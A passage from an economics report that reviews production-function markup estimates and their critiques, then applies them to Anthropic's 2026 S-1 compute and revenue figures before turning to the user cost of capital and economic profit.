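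Several economists have proposed fixes. Mert Demirer uses the ratio of materials to labour to infer how productive each firm's labour is, much as Olley and Pakes used investment to infer overall productivity. Ulrich Doraszelski and Jordi Jaumandreu let the elasticities of labour and materials vary between firms but assume that their sum is constant. Both approaches need data on quantities, while Raval's method needs only data on costs. It groups plants by their ratio of labour cost to materials cost and calculates elasticities from the cost shares within each group. In the simulations in Raval (2023), *Online Appendix for "A Flexible Cost Share Approach to Markup Estimation"*, this method's markups from different inputs match each other and the true markups.

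Raval's repair, however, assumes constant returns to scale, so average cost equals marginal cost and the markup equals revenue divided by total cost. For a firm with large up-front costs, that assumption removes the difference between a high markup and a high profit, which the researcher wanted to measure.

### Do the implied costs make sense?

When the 2017 version of the markup study came out, the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017) pointed out that markups could rise because of more monopoly or because fixed costs had risen, with firms earning close to zero profit. The identity from Syverson's work can turn this into a test. Rearranged, it reads

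returns to scale = markup × (1 − profit share of revenue)

The 1980 estimates from De Loecker and colleagues imply returns to scale of 1.20 (1.21 × 0.99), and their 2016 estimates imply 1.48 (1.61 × 0.92). If returns to scale stayed constant as a firm grew, doubling its output would have added 78 percent to its total cost in 1980 and 60 percent in 2016. That would be a huge change in technology for a whole economy. In 1997 Basu and John Fernald estimated that a typical US industry has constant or slightly decreasing returns to scale.

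Overhead's share of total cost, which was 15 percent in 1980 and 21 percent in 2016, offers a rough check. If overhead is the only fixed cost and each unit costs the same to make, these shares imply returns to scale of 1.18 (1 / 0.85) in 1980 and 1.27 (1 / 0.79) in 2016. The 1980 figure fits the estimated markup almost exactly. For 2016, returns to scale of 1.27 and a profit share of 8 percent would imply a markup of 1.38, compared with the estimated 1.61.

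Averaging can explain the gap, as De Loecker and colleagues argued in their reply to Basu, but then 1.61 is not the markup of a typical firm or of the listed companies taken together. Basu's complaint that the number implies implausible profits is fair if someone uses it as the markup of the American economy.

### The missing companies

Benkard and colleagues restored the observations missing from the 2020 study and found a much smaller rise in markups. The study's code had dropped every company-year without a figure for capital or for selling and administrative expenses, although the markup formula needs neither. Ford, Delta Air Lines, United Parcel Service and Citigroup are among the companies that have not reported selling and administrative expenses consistently. Companies that don't report these expenses have a higher cost of goods sold and lower sales, so their markups are lower, and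 the gap has grown over time. Leaving them out therefore made the measured rise in markups steeper.

Restoring them also brings back banks and insurers. The database counts the interest a lender receives as sales but usually doesn't count the interest it pays as part of the cost of goods sold. By this measure, the markup of the mortgage company Fannie Mae rose from 267 percent in 2011 to 2,130 percent in 2016. Benkard and colleagues therefore put most weight on the results without financial firms. In those results, the markups of existing companies fell on average after 1980, and only the shift of sales towards high-markup companies kept the overall average from falling too.

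De Loecker and colleagues replied in October 2025. According to their abstract, reproduced by the Japanese economics blog himaginary (2025) in *市場支配力の増加とそれがマクロ経済において持つ意味*, the new results come entirely from small pharmaceutical companies that report costs but almost no sales, which distort the elasticity for a whole sector. Benkard and colleagues then removed all pharmaceutical companies from the data and got nearly the same result. They said that De Loecker and colleagues had removed only the pharmaceutical companies with unusually low markups and kept those with unusually high ones. The rejoinder is persuasive on this point because it treats both kinds of outlier alike.

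It is less clear whether the restored companies' markups are accurate. A company that doesn't report overhead separately may include some of it in the cost of goods sold, which would make its markup look too low. Benkard and colleagues found no systematic problem with the quality of these records, but the higher costs they found are what one would expect if the cost of goods sold included overhead. In that case, the argument about missing companies partly repeats Traina's, because some overhead would be counted as variable cost for the restored companies but not for the others.

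The level of markups looks even less reliable in the study's supplementary estimates. De Loecker and colleagues checked their results against census data on individual establishments, using labour as the flexible input. For wholesalers, the census markups fell from 14 in 1982 to 6 in 2012, whereas company accounts gave a steady 1.15 or so. A markup of 14 would mean that wholesalers charged fourteen times what their goods cost them, which is implausible. The method divides labour's output elasticity by payroll's share of revenue. That share is small for wholesalers, so the estimated markup is large unless the elasticity is equally small.

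### Asking the firms

Since no one can observe true markups, Mengano (2025), in *Markup Dynamics Revisited*, compared estimates with what companies reported. In early 2010, a survey asked manufacturers in several European countries whether their margins had risen, fallen or stayed the same between 2007 and 2008. Only 11 percent said their margins had risen. Mengano estimated the same companies' markups from their accounts and found that 47 percent were falling, which leaves 53 percent rising. The estimate contradicted the survey answer for more than half of the companies.

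This directly challenges De Ridder and colleagues' claim that trends are reliable, because the survey answers do not depend on the formula. Mengano found about the same mismatch with a fixed elasticity as with one that could vary with each company's inputs. The mismatch differed greatly between countries. In Spain, 93 percent of companies had not reported higher margins, while 45 percent had falling markups in the estimates. In Britain the figures were 80 and 81 percent.

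The comparison has weaknesses, though. Mengano counts the 89 percent of companies that didn't report a higher margin as having lower ones, but some of them said their margins were unchanged. Managers may also have been thinking of their overall profit margin, which falls in a recession because fixed costs are spread over fewer sales, even if the gap between price and marginal cost stays the same.

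Mengano's argument that a smaller margin always means a smaller markup also fails when costs are falling. If a firm's marginal cost drops from $5 to $4.50 and it cuts its price from $10 to $9.40, its margin shrinks from $5 to $4.90 but its markup rises from 2 to 2.09. The comparison covers a single year at the start of a financial crisis, when firms had little time to adjust their purchases, so it is good evidence against reading much into one year's change in estimated markups but weaker evidence against trends over decades.

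### What the estimates can still support

The method's findings about differences in markups between firms withstand criticism best, though they have limits. De Loecker and colleagues and their critics, Benkard and colleagues, agree that the gap between a group of US companies with very high markups and the rest has widened since 1980, and that sales have shifted towards high-markup companies. However, Benkard and colleagues' estimate of the increase at the top is about half as large. Rankings of individual firms are more reliable within an industry than across industries. When De Ridder and colleagues pooled French firms across industries, the correlation between markups from revenue and markups from quantities fell from 0.61 to 0.34, because industries differ in technology. Raval's results suggest that even within an industry, a firm with unusual technology can rank near the top or the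 bottom, depending on which input is used to estimate its markup.

A trend is believable if production technology has not changed much and the accounts have classified costs in the same way throughout. US listed companies meet neither condition well over forty years. Their average markup, weighted by sales, rose after 1980 by about 5 points in the lowest of these estimates and 40 in the highest. The result also depends on the weights. A company with a high markup has large sales relative to its costs, so it counts for less in an average weighted by costs. Benkard and colleagues found little or no change in that average. The method therefore gives much better evidence that sales have moved towards high-markup companies than that American companies in general have gained market power.

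Economists need data on prices and quantities to estimate the level of markups. In the French records, the aggregate markup was 1.45 when De Ridder and colleagues used quantities and 1.08 when they used revenue, although the two series moved together over the decade. If returns to scale were 1.2, a markup of 1.45 would mean that firms kept 17 percent of their revenue as economic profit. A markup of 1.08 would mean that they lost 11 percent, so an economist looking for monopoly rents would reach opposite conclusions about the same firms in the same years.

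## What happens when the method is applied to a frontier AI firm?

The markup formula requires a firm's revenue, its spending on one flexible input and the output elasticity of that input. Until October 2026, outsiders had only leaks and estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI. Google publishes accounts, but it doesn't separate the cost of its models from its other costs. On October 26 Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration statement required before a company sells shares to the American public, and a week later it added third-quarter results. The filings give exact revenue, but their figure for compute spending includes costs that the formula should exclude, and they don't give the elasticity.

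### Two companies, one set of public accounts

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. Two days earlier, the company had estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). It sold the shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The opening price briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

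Anthropic's two trillion dollar valuation is more than fifty times its sales over the previous twelve months. De Loecker and colleagues put that ratio at about 1.5 for US listed companies as a whole in 2016. Investors must expect Anthropic to make far larger profits later, but the ratio doesn't show whether those profits would come from market power or from growth.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, which put its valuation at $852 billion. By July, SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, had noted reports of a delay until 2027, and in late October Parekh (2026), in *AI*, still expected a 2027 listing. OpenAI has therefore published no prospectus, and the only detailed figures for 2026 are Anthropic's.

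The table's figures are in billions of dollars. Rijo took the revenue and operating results from the filings. The compute expense comes from *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches technology firms. The figures for the earlier quarters were calculated from the profile's totals and ratios.

| 2026, $ billion | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
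| Compute and infrastructure expense | 3.39 | 5.56 | 9.86 |
| Other operating expenses | 3.01 | 5.03 | 7.66 |
| Operating result | −1.67 | +0.97 | −0.57 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |

Anthropic calls the last row compute efficiency. According to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026), the figure was about 0.40 in early 2025 and still just under 0.70 at the end of that year. It then tripled in two quarters before falling back. Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost more than its long contracts, and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

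Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's own adjusted margin, which excludes stock-based pay as well as the donations, fell from 19 percent of revenue to 15 percent. The company also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, but $21.9 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing instruments, which do not affect what it charges for a token or what it spends to produce one.

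Compute efficiency is one divided by compute's share of revenue, so with all compute as the input the markup formula shortens to

markup = θ × compute efficiency

The compute expense covers training as well as serving, including training for models the firm has not yet released. It therefore can't be used to calculate a gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of delivering what the firm sold. Sacra warns readers against treating the ratio as a gross margin.

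### What does the 85 percent margin measure?

Soon after the first filing, Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, highlighted a much higher margin of 85 percent. That figure can't be net of all compute, because subtracting the whole compute expense leaves 52 percent of revenue in the second quarter and 42 percent in the third, before any staff costs.

The 85 percent figure is most likely the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. In September, *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (Dina, 2026) reported a margin of 80 percent that excluded the cost of training. If the 85 percent figure uses the same definition and covers the second quarter, Anthropic spent 15 percent of its revenue, or $1.7 billion, on serving customers. That would be 31 percent of its compute expense. With an 80 percent margin, it would have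 spent $2.3 billion, or 42 percent of its compute expense.

Other estimates are much lower. Before Anthropic published its accounts, the financial data company PitchBook (2026) inferred a gross margin of about 44 percent for the second quarter. That is too low if it subtracts only serving costs, since the filings show that Anthropic kept 52 percent of its revenue even after paying for training compute. PitchBook's figure could still be right if it also subtracts costs other than compute, such as customer support or fees to the cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models.

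SemiAnalysis estimated that the gross margin on inference rose from about 38 percent to over 70 percent within a year, according to a reconstruction of its argument on Brad DeLong's blog. A margin of 38 percent means price is 1.6 times the average cost of serving. At 70 percent it is 3.3 times, and at 85 percent it is 6.7 times. At high margins, small differences in what a firm counts as a serving cost change this ratio a lot. For example, a firm can raise its margin by classifying the computing for free accounts as marketing, without any change in the computing itself.

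### How other developers divide their compute

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI spent $34 billion and took in $13.07 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Other charges, of the kind that arise when a company revalues its financing instruments, raised the net loss to $60.4 billion. Close to half of all costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute and one of its investors. If all of that paid for compute, OpenAI took in about 77 cents per dollar of compute, near Anthropic's ratio at the end of 2025. This estimate is crude, because OpenAI may pay Microsoft for other things and may buy compute elsewhere.

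Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's spending, has split the costs of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into training and serving. MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller Chinese companies that went public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. The Anthropic column is based on press reports of internal figures, and Epoch AI calls it somewhat speculative. The last three rows below are calculated from the others.

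| $ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Training compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Serving compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff and other | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |
| Serving share of compute | 40% | 21% | 5% |
| Revenue / all compute | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Revenue / serving compute | 1.7 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

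Anthropic's filings allow a partial check on Epoch AI's numbers. The company reported $4.4 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2025, and its revenue and compute efficiency in the fourth quarter imply about $3.0 billion more. The total of about $7.4 billion is a little above Epoch AI's $6.8 billion, so the press reports were roughly right about the sum, but the filings can't be used to check the split.

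Z.ai shows how badly a markup can mislead. It earned three dollars for every dollar it spent on serving, the highest ratio of the three firms, but its revenue covered only 9 percent of its total costs. Using all compute instead gives a markup of 0.14, which would imply that Z.ai sold its output for a seventh of what it cost to produce, but most of that compute went into models it had yet to sell.

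### Bounding the markup

With so much unknown, the useful exercise is to try plausible values and see how far the answer moves. Let s be the share of the compute expense that counts as the flexible input. Then

markup = θ × revenue / (s × compute expense)

The values of θ and s below are assumptions. An elasticity of 1 means that twice as many chips produce twice as many tokens, as Hao and Merrill's cost formula implies for serving. In a cost-minimising firm with constant returns to scale, an input's elasticity equals its share of total cost. The lower value of 0.6 is slightly above compute's 56 percent share of Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter. The one-third share is close to what an 85 percent serving margin would imply, and falls between Epoch AI's estimates for MiniMax and Anthropic.

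| Compute counted as the flexible input | Elasticity | Markup, April–June | Markup, July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.03 |
| All of it | 1 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| One-third | 0.6 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| One-third | 1 | 6.2 | 5.2 |

The third-quarter markup estimates run from 1.03 to 5.2. At the low end, Anthropic would have almost no power over price. By the Lerner rule, a profit-maximising firm with a markup of 1.03 would lose about 33 percent of its sales if it raised its price by 1 percent, compared with about 1.2 percent at a markup of 5.2. The markup could be higher still, since a serving share of one-fifth, like MiniMax's, would give 8.6.

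Setting the elasticity equal to compute's share of operating expenses doesn't help, because the formula then reduces to revenue divided by total expenses, which is 1.09 in the second quarter and 0.97 in the third. That ratio restates the operating result and would be the same for any firm with those totals, however it set its prices.

All four rows of the table are consistent with Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter, which was 3 percent of revenue. Under the identity linking markups, returns to scale and profit, that loss fits a markup of 1.03 with returns to scale of 1.07, or a markup of 5.2 with returns to scale of 5.3. The identity applies strictly to economic profit, so the operating loss is only a proxy.

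A constant error in the elasticity wouldn't change the trend, but a change in the share of compute used for serving could. If that share stayed the same, the markup in every row falls by 17 percent between the two quarters, which looks like a loss of market power. If serving instead took 40 percent of compute in the second quarter and 30 percent in the third, as it might if Anthropic used most of its extra capacity for training, the markup at an elasticity of 1 would have risen from 5.2 to 5.7. Anthropic hasn't published the serving share, so the direction of the trend is uncertain.

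### Chips that do two jobs

An AI developer can use the same chip to answer customers in the afternoon and to run experiments at night, so any split of its cost between training and serving depends on an accounting rule. Suppose a firm rents 100 chips. Customers' requests occupy 60 of them at the busiest hour and 33 on average, and researchers use whatever is free. Serving accounts for 33 percent of the cost if the firm divides it by hours of use, and 60 percent if the firm counts the chips it would have to rent only to serve customers. Accountants could defend either rule, but when applied to Anthropic's third quarter at an elasticity of 1, the first gives a markup of 5.2 and the second gives 2.9.

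When chips are scarce, the opportunity cost of serving another customer is the research that has to wait. Anthropic's managers may have a good idea of what a delayed training run would cost them, but that cost does not appear in the company's accounts.

Training also takes longer than serving to bring in revenue. According to Lorica, models that Anthropic released in the six months before September brought in more than 80 percent of third-quarter revenue. The company paid for much of their training in earlier quarters, when its compute bill was far smaller, while the training it paid for in the third quarter will mostly bring in revenue later. Under the same one-third assumption, matching third-quarter revenue with that quarter's serving compute and the previous quarter's training compute raises revenue per dollar of compute from 1.7 to 2.4. A company whose compute bill grows 78 percent in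 one quarter therefore looks much less profitable than it would if it stopped growing.

The control-function approach also has a problem here, because it treats productivity as outside a firm's control. AI developers raise their productivity by spending on training compute, which produces better models and cheaper ways of running them. Next year's productivity therefore depends on this year's spending on compute, the input whose elasticity the researcher wants to measure.

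### Paying for capacity whether or not anyone uses it

Some of Anthropic's compute comes close to being a flexible input. According to SpaceX's prospectus, the company has agreed to supply Anthropic with capacity through May 2029 for $1.25 billion a month, but either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. At the other extreme, Anthropic has signed a twenty-year lease with TeraWulf, a data-centre company, for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky.

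The larger contracts look more like the lease. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted seven agreements worth $630 billion, of which 70 percent by value are non-cancellable. In the amended filing, all purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September. Customers have committed to much less, with contracts that guaranteed Anthropic $13.8 billion of future revenue at the end of September. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stressed that Anthropic must pay while its customers can leave.

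The formula fails predictably under contracts like these. If Anthropic's sales stayed at their third-quarter level for a year, they would bring in $67.8 billion. If the $69.8 billion of payments all became compute expense in that same year, revenue per dollar of compute would fall to 0.97. With an elasticity of 1 and all compute as the input, the estimated markup would drop from 1.72 to 0.97, although neither the price of a token nor the number of chips needed to produce it had changed. The true markup would rise, because with idle chips already paid for, the marginal cost of more tokens would be close to zero.

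When compute is scarce, the formula makes the opposite error and overstates the markup. It values all compute at its average price, but a firm that has used up its long-term contracts must serve the next token on more expensive short-term capacity, so its marginal cost is higher than that average. Half of Anthropic's third-quarter compute expense was for short-term capacity, so this error probably affects the table's last column.

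Anthropic rented nearly all its computing in the first half of 2026, so it spent only $482 million on capital equipment. Its rental bill was close to a yearly user cost that the supplier had already worked out. Anthropic has now begun to buy chips for some dedicated data centres and will record their cost gradually, as depreciation. A researcher comparing its expenses in 2026 and 2028 could therefore mistake a change in accounting for a change in market power.

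### What counts as a unit of output?

The formula also needs a measure of output, and tokens are the obvious but awkward unit because their prices vary by model and plan. According to Sacra, Anthropic charges $10 for a million output tokens from Sonnet 5.5, $20 from Opus 5.5 and $50 from Fable 5.1. Subscriptions, which brought in 21 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, have usage allowances instead of a price per token. If more customers moved to Fable, Anthropic's revenue per token would rise without any change in its prices, so the researcher would have to treat a Fable token as either a different product or a larger quantity of the same one.

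Quality also changes within each product line. Suppose a customer pays $2 for the 100,000 Opus output tokens needed to fix a software bug, and a new version of the model fixes the same bug with 50,000 tokens, for $1. A researcher who counts tokens would conclude that output had halved at an unchanged price, while one who counts bugs fixed would conclude that the price had halved at unchanged output. This problem keeps recurring because new models arrive every few months.

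Anthropic estimated that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. This implies that its average price fell by a little over 3 percent and that usage grew by about 52 percent after adjusting for the lower prices. But the estimate doesn't count a better model at the old price as a price cut, so the price of a finished task may have fallen much more.

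Anthropic may not keep all the revenue it reports. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, note that more than 40 percent of its revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic doesn't disclose what it pays each of them. If, for illustration, the marketplaces kept 20 percent of those sales and Anthropic recorded the full price as revenue, it would keep about 9 percent less than it reports, and the highest third-quarter markup in the table would fall from 5.2 to 4.7. This matters less than the serving share, but it raises the question of whether a markup should use the price the customer pays or the price the developer receives.

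### Seven quarters and a handful of firms

Researchers estimate elasticities from large numbers of firms that share a technology. But Anthropic has published figures for seven quarters, and OpenAI's reported accounts cover a single year. MiniMax and Z.ai are too small and too different from those two firms to add useful data. Using a single elasticity for all four would require assuming that a firm devoting 5 percent of its compute to customers has the same technology as one devoting 40 percent.

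With so little data, the method gives Anthropic very different markups in consecutive quarters. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, its compute expense rose by 64 percent and its revenue by 144 percent. Calculated in logarithms, as the method requires, the elasticity is 1.8. Between the second and third quarters, compute expense rose by 78 percent and revenue by 47 percent, so the elasticity is 0.67. Multiplying each elasticity by compute efficiency gives a markup of 3.8 for the second quarter and 1.15 for the third.

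No technology changes that much in three months. Like the furniture maker's 1.85, the first figure is too high because better models and more customers arrived along with the extra chips, and the calculation attributes all the revenue growth to the chips. The second is too low because some of the extra spending went on higher prices for compute and some on training models that had not yet brought in revenue. Both figures are also elasticities of revenue, not of output.

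Hall's comparison of changes in cost and output doesn't require an estimate of the elasticity, but it does no better with these numbers. Anthropic gained $3.15 of revenue for each extra dollar of compute in the second quarter. It gained $1.39 in the third, even with the $600 million of price cuts added back.

Rapid efficiency gains make matters worse because they don't affect every input equally. If SemiAnalysis's estimate is right, the serving cost behind each dollar of revenue fell from 62 cents to less than 30 cents in a year as hardware and software improved. Those gains make chips more productive, but not lawyers or salespeople. They resemble the labour-saving technology that Raval blamed for conflicting markups. His remedy was to group firms with a similar mix of inputs, but there are too few frontier developers to do that.

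### The figures that would narrow the range

The highest third-quarter estimate is five times the lowest. The serving share accounts for a factor of three, and the elasticity for a factor of about 1.7. The most valuable disclosure would therefore be how Anthropic's compute expense splits between training and serving, along with the rule it uses to divide shared chips. If Anthropic confirmed a serving share of one-third, the range would shrink to between 3.1 and 5.2. MiniMax and Z.ai published such a split when they went public, so the request is practical.

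The next most useful figures would be monthly tokens, revenue and chip-hours for each model. With these, a researcher could estimate how token output changes with chip-hours within a single company, where the technology is at least known, and could distinguish price changes from customers switching to more expensive models. The researcher would still have to judge how much better one model's tokens are than another's, perhaps from the prices customers are willing to pay when both are on sale.

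Researchers would also need to know how much of the contracted capacity sits idle, and what Anthropic pays for the next block of chips when it runs short. These figures would show whether marginal cost in a given month is close to zero or well above the average. Strauss and O'Reilly objected in early November that Anthropic had not yet filed the contracts under which the big cloud companies supply its computing power, and they urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to ask for more. Data on payments to cloud marketplaces would answer a smaller question, how much revenue the developer keeps. OpenAI's prospectus, if it appears next year, could provide comparable quarterly figures for a second large company.

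With these disclosures, researchers would have little need for the production-function method. Anyone who knew Anthropic's serving cost, its spare capacity and the price of its next chip could calculate the markup on a token directly, without estimating an elasticity.

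## What return must compute, models and data earn?

Economists can also look for monopoly profits without estimating marginal cost or an output elasticity. They subtract a firm's running costs from its revenue, then subtract an estimate of what its capital cost for the year, and call the remainder economic profit. To do this, they have to decide which spending created capital, how fast that capital loses value and what return investors could have earned elsewhere. All three are hard to settle for a frontier AI firm.

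### Charging firms rent on their own assets

A firm that rented all its equipment could read its capital costs off its invoices. Most firms own at least some of it, so economists estimate what it would have cost to rent. In 1967 Robert Hall, who later devised the markup method, and Dale Jorgenson published the formula that economists still use:

user cost per dollar of capital = (r − π + δ) × (1 − zτ) / (1 − τ)

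Here r is the return that lenders and shareholders require, δ is the depreciation rate and π is the expected yearly change in the price of a new asset of the same kind. Basu's simpler version counts a falling price as part of depreciation. If chips of a given power become 25 percent cheaper every year, π is −0.25, which adds 25 cents to the yearly cost of each dollar's worth of chips. The last term accounts for tax, where τ is the corporate tax rate and z is the share of the purchase price that the firm can deduct from taxable profit, after discounting later deductions. If the firm can deduct everything at once, z is 1 and the tax term disappears.

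*Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (Barkai 2020) gives the example of a firm with an office worth $880,000 and laptops worth $70,000. The office has a user cost of 5 percent, or $44,000 a year, and the laptops have one of 41 percent, or $28,700. The firm's value added, which is its revenue minus what it buys from other firms, is $500,000, and it pays its staff $360,000. Subtracting staff pay and both capital costs from value added leaves an economic profit of $67,300, or 13 percent of value added. The laptops are only 7 percent of the firm's capital but 39 percent of its capital cost. A frontier AI firm's main assets lose value at least as quickly as laptops.

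### What is the remainder?

Barkai applied the formula to all US nonfinancial corporations from 1984 to 2014. The return investors required fell from 11.3 to 6.3 percent, mostly because interest rates fell, and the user cost of capital fell from 18.9 to 13.3 percent. Companies did not buy enough extra capital to make up for the lower cost, so capital's share of value added fell from 32 to 25 percent. Labour's share also fell, and economic profit rose from −5.6 to 7.9 percent of value added, a gain worth $1.2 trillion in 2014. The trend is more credible than the level, because the negative figure for 1984 implies that American companies as a group were not earning back their cost of capital.

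Barkai tested whether capital missing from the national accounts could explain the rise. Adding estimates of the value of advertising, staff training and organisation explained about 1 of the 13.5 points. Barkai then tried a wide range of hypothetical histories for the missing capital, and none explained the whole rise. Those that explained at least half required $22 trillion of missing capital in 2014, over 50 percent more than all the capital in the official figures. They also required a depreciation rate of 10 percent or less, compared with official estimates of about 22 percent for software and research.

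Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman warned in 2019 that the remainder could be rent, unmeasured capital or an error in the required return. They calculated what each explanation would imply if it accounted for the whole remainder, as Crouzet and Eberly (2023) recount in *Rents and Intangible Capital*. If the remainder is all rent, the profit share rose by about 13 points, close to Barkai's figure. If it is all unmeasured capital, that capital must have made up about 40 percent of all business capital since 1970. If it is all an error in the required return, investors must have demanded more compensation for risk as interest rates fell. Karabarbounis and Neiman thought the last explanation was the most likely.

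Barkai assumed a constant premium for the risk of owning shares. Letting that premium rise by 3 percentage points over the thirty years made the increase in the profit share about a third smaller, so a modest error in the required return would probably not explain the whole increase. For an AI company the error could be much larger, because investors have only a few years of results by which to judge its risk. Unmeasured capital is also a more likely explanation for its apparent profits, since almost everything it builds is intangible.

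### Splitting a company's value

Crouzet and Eberly estimate rents and intangible capital together, starting from what a company is worth. If a firm has only physical capital and earns no rents, investors should value it at about what its buildings and machines would cost to replace. Crouzet and Eberly divide any value above that into the intangible capital itself, the rents earned on physical capital and the rents earned on intangible capital. In the simplest version of their model, for each dollar of physical capital,

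extra value = S + m(r + δ₁) / (r − g) + mS(r + δ₂) / (r − g)

S is the amount of intangible capital per dollar of physical capital, and m is the percentage by which the firm's income exceeds its user cost. The depreciation rates of physical and intangible capital are δ₁ and δ₂, and g is the firm's growth rate.

Suppose a firm has 100 of physical capital that depreciates at 10 percent a year and 50 of intangible capital that depreciates at 30 percent. Investors require an 8 percent return, so the annual user cost is 18 for the physical capital and 19 for the intangible capital. If the firm earns 10 percent more than the total user cost of 37, its rents are 3.7 a year. If those rents grow at 3 percent a year and investors discount them at 8 percent, they are worth 3.7 / 0.05, or 74. The firm is then worth 224, including its 150 of capital. An economist who overlooked the intangible capital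 would attribute 124 of that to rents instead of 74. Intangibles are a third of the capital but generate just over half of the rents, because their faster depreciation gives them a higher user cost per unit of capital.

To estimate m, Crouzet and Eberly divide a firm's income from capital by its user cost, and they infer the discount rate from company valuations instead of adding a risk premium to an interest rate. They estimated that rents at US corporations outside finance rose from 1.5 percent of value added in 1985 to 7.7 percent in 2015, about half the increase Barkai found. They also estimated that the user cost of capital fell only from 17.1 to 15.2 percent. When they studied listed companies and counted organisational know-how as capital, the estimated rents roughly halved again. In technology and healthcare, however, the largest part of the extra value was rents on intangible capital.

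Their method can't show whether those rents come from market power. Their m depends only on the ratio of the markup to returns to scale, so a firm with a high markup can look the same as one whose costs rise steeply as it expands. The model also assumes steady growth at a rate below r, so it can't be applied to Anthropic while its revenue is growing far faster than that.

### Turning research into capital

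American accounting rules require firms to deduct most in-house research from profit in the year they pay for it, as if it had no further value. To treat it as capital instead, economists add each year's research spending to a running stock and subtract depreciation:

stock next year = (1 − δ) × stock this year + research spending

They then add the year's research spending back to profit, because it bought an asset, and subtract the user cost of the research stock. If a firm's research is growing quickly, the spending exceeds the user cost, and its profit is higher than its accounts show. In a shrinking firm, profit is lower than the accounts show.

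Rajgopal, Srivastava and Zhao (2020), in *Do Digital Technology Firms Earn Excess Profits?*, made this kind of adjustment for US listed companies. They treated research spending as an asset that lasts five years, and half of selling and administrative spending as an asset that lasts three. They compared each year's cash income with the capital invested, then calculated the internal rate of return, the discount rate at which an investment's later income exactly repays its cost. Amazon's ordinary accounting return was under 4 percent in the 2010s, but its internal rate of return was above 30 percent. Apple, Microsoft and Alphabet earned between 30 and 50 percent after 2008. Companies that the Justice Department's antitrust division had investigated averaged 13 percent. Even if the technology companies' true returns were half these estimates, they would be well above the cost of capital. Rajgopal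 and colleagues could not say whether those returns came from anticompetitive conduct or innovation.

An economist could value a trained model at its development cost, its replacement cost (what it would cost to develop an equally good model now), or the income it will bring in. Replacement cost is the best guide to a competitive return because it is what an entrant would have to pay. It can fall quickly: if better training methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of ability, the model loses half its value by this measure, even though it works as well as before.

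Valuing a model by its income can hide the rent. The invented firm from the start of this report had a cheap model that cost 30 to develop and earned 80 above serving costs a year later. At a required return of 15 percent, that income is worth 69.6 when the firm finishes the model. If its accountants recorded the model at that value instead of its cost, the user cost would be 80 and the economic profit zero. The same thing happens when another company buys the firm and records the model at the price it paid.

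Data is harder to value because a firm can use the same dataset for several models. The firm knows what it paid for licensed data and for data written by experts, but it collects records of how customers use the product at no extra charge, so its accounts may assign them no value. An economist could estimate what rivals would pay for similar records, or how much more compute the firm would need to train an equally good model without them. Suppose that 12 of the 70 spent on the firm's expensive model went on data that lasts four years instead of one. The yearly cost of the data falls from 13.8 to 4.8, and the firm's economic profit rises from −0.5 to 8.5. If only a firm that already had millions of customers could have collected the data, entrants could not buy it at any price, and part of the income from the data might be rent.

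### How long does a model last?

The expensive model cost 70 and lost all its value in one year, so the firm roughly broke even. If the same model lasts two years and loses value evenly, the firm loses 35 in the first year and owes investors 10.5, for a user cost of 45.5 instead of 80.5. Economic profit rises from −0.5 to 34.5, even though the price of a token and the cost of serving one are unchanged. The table shows first-year results for other lifetimes.

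| Life of the model | Loss of value | Required return | User cost | Economic profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months, then a second model | 140 | 10.5 | 150.5 | −70.5 |
| One year | 70 | 10.5 | 80.5 | −0.5 |
| Two years | 35 | 10.5 | 45.5 | 34.5 |
| Three years | 23.3 | 10.5 | 33.8 | 46.2 |
| Six years | 11.7 | 10.5 | 22.2 | 57.8 |

For assets this short-lived, their lifetime matters more than the required return. If investors in the two-year model required 25 percent instead of 15, the profit would still be 27.5. Barkai's results for the whole economy depend much more on the required return, because buildings and machinery last longer.

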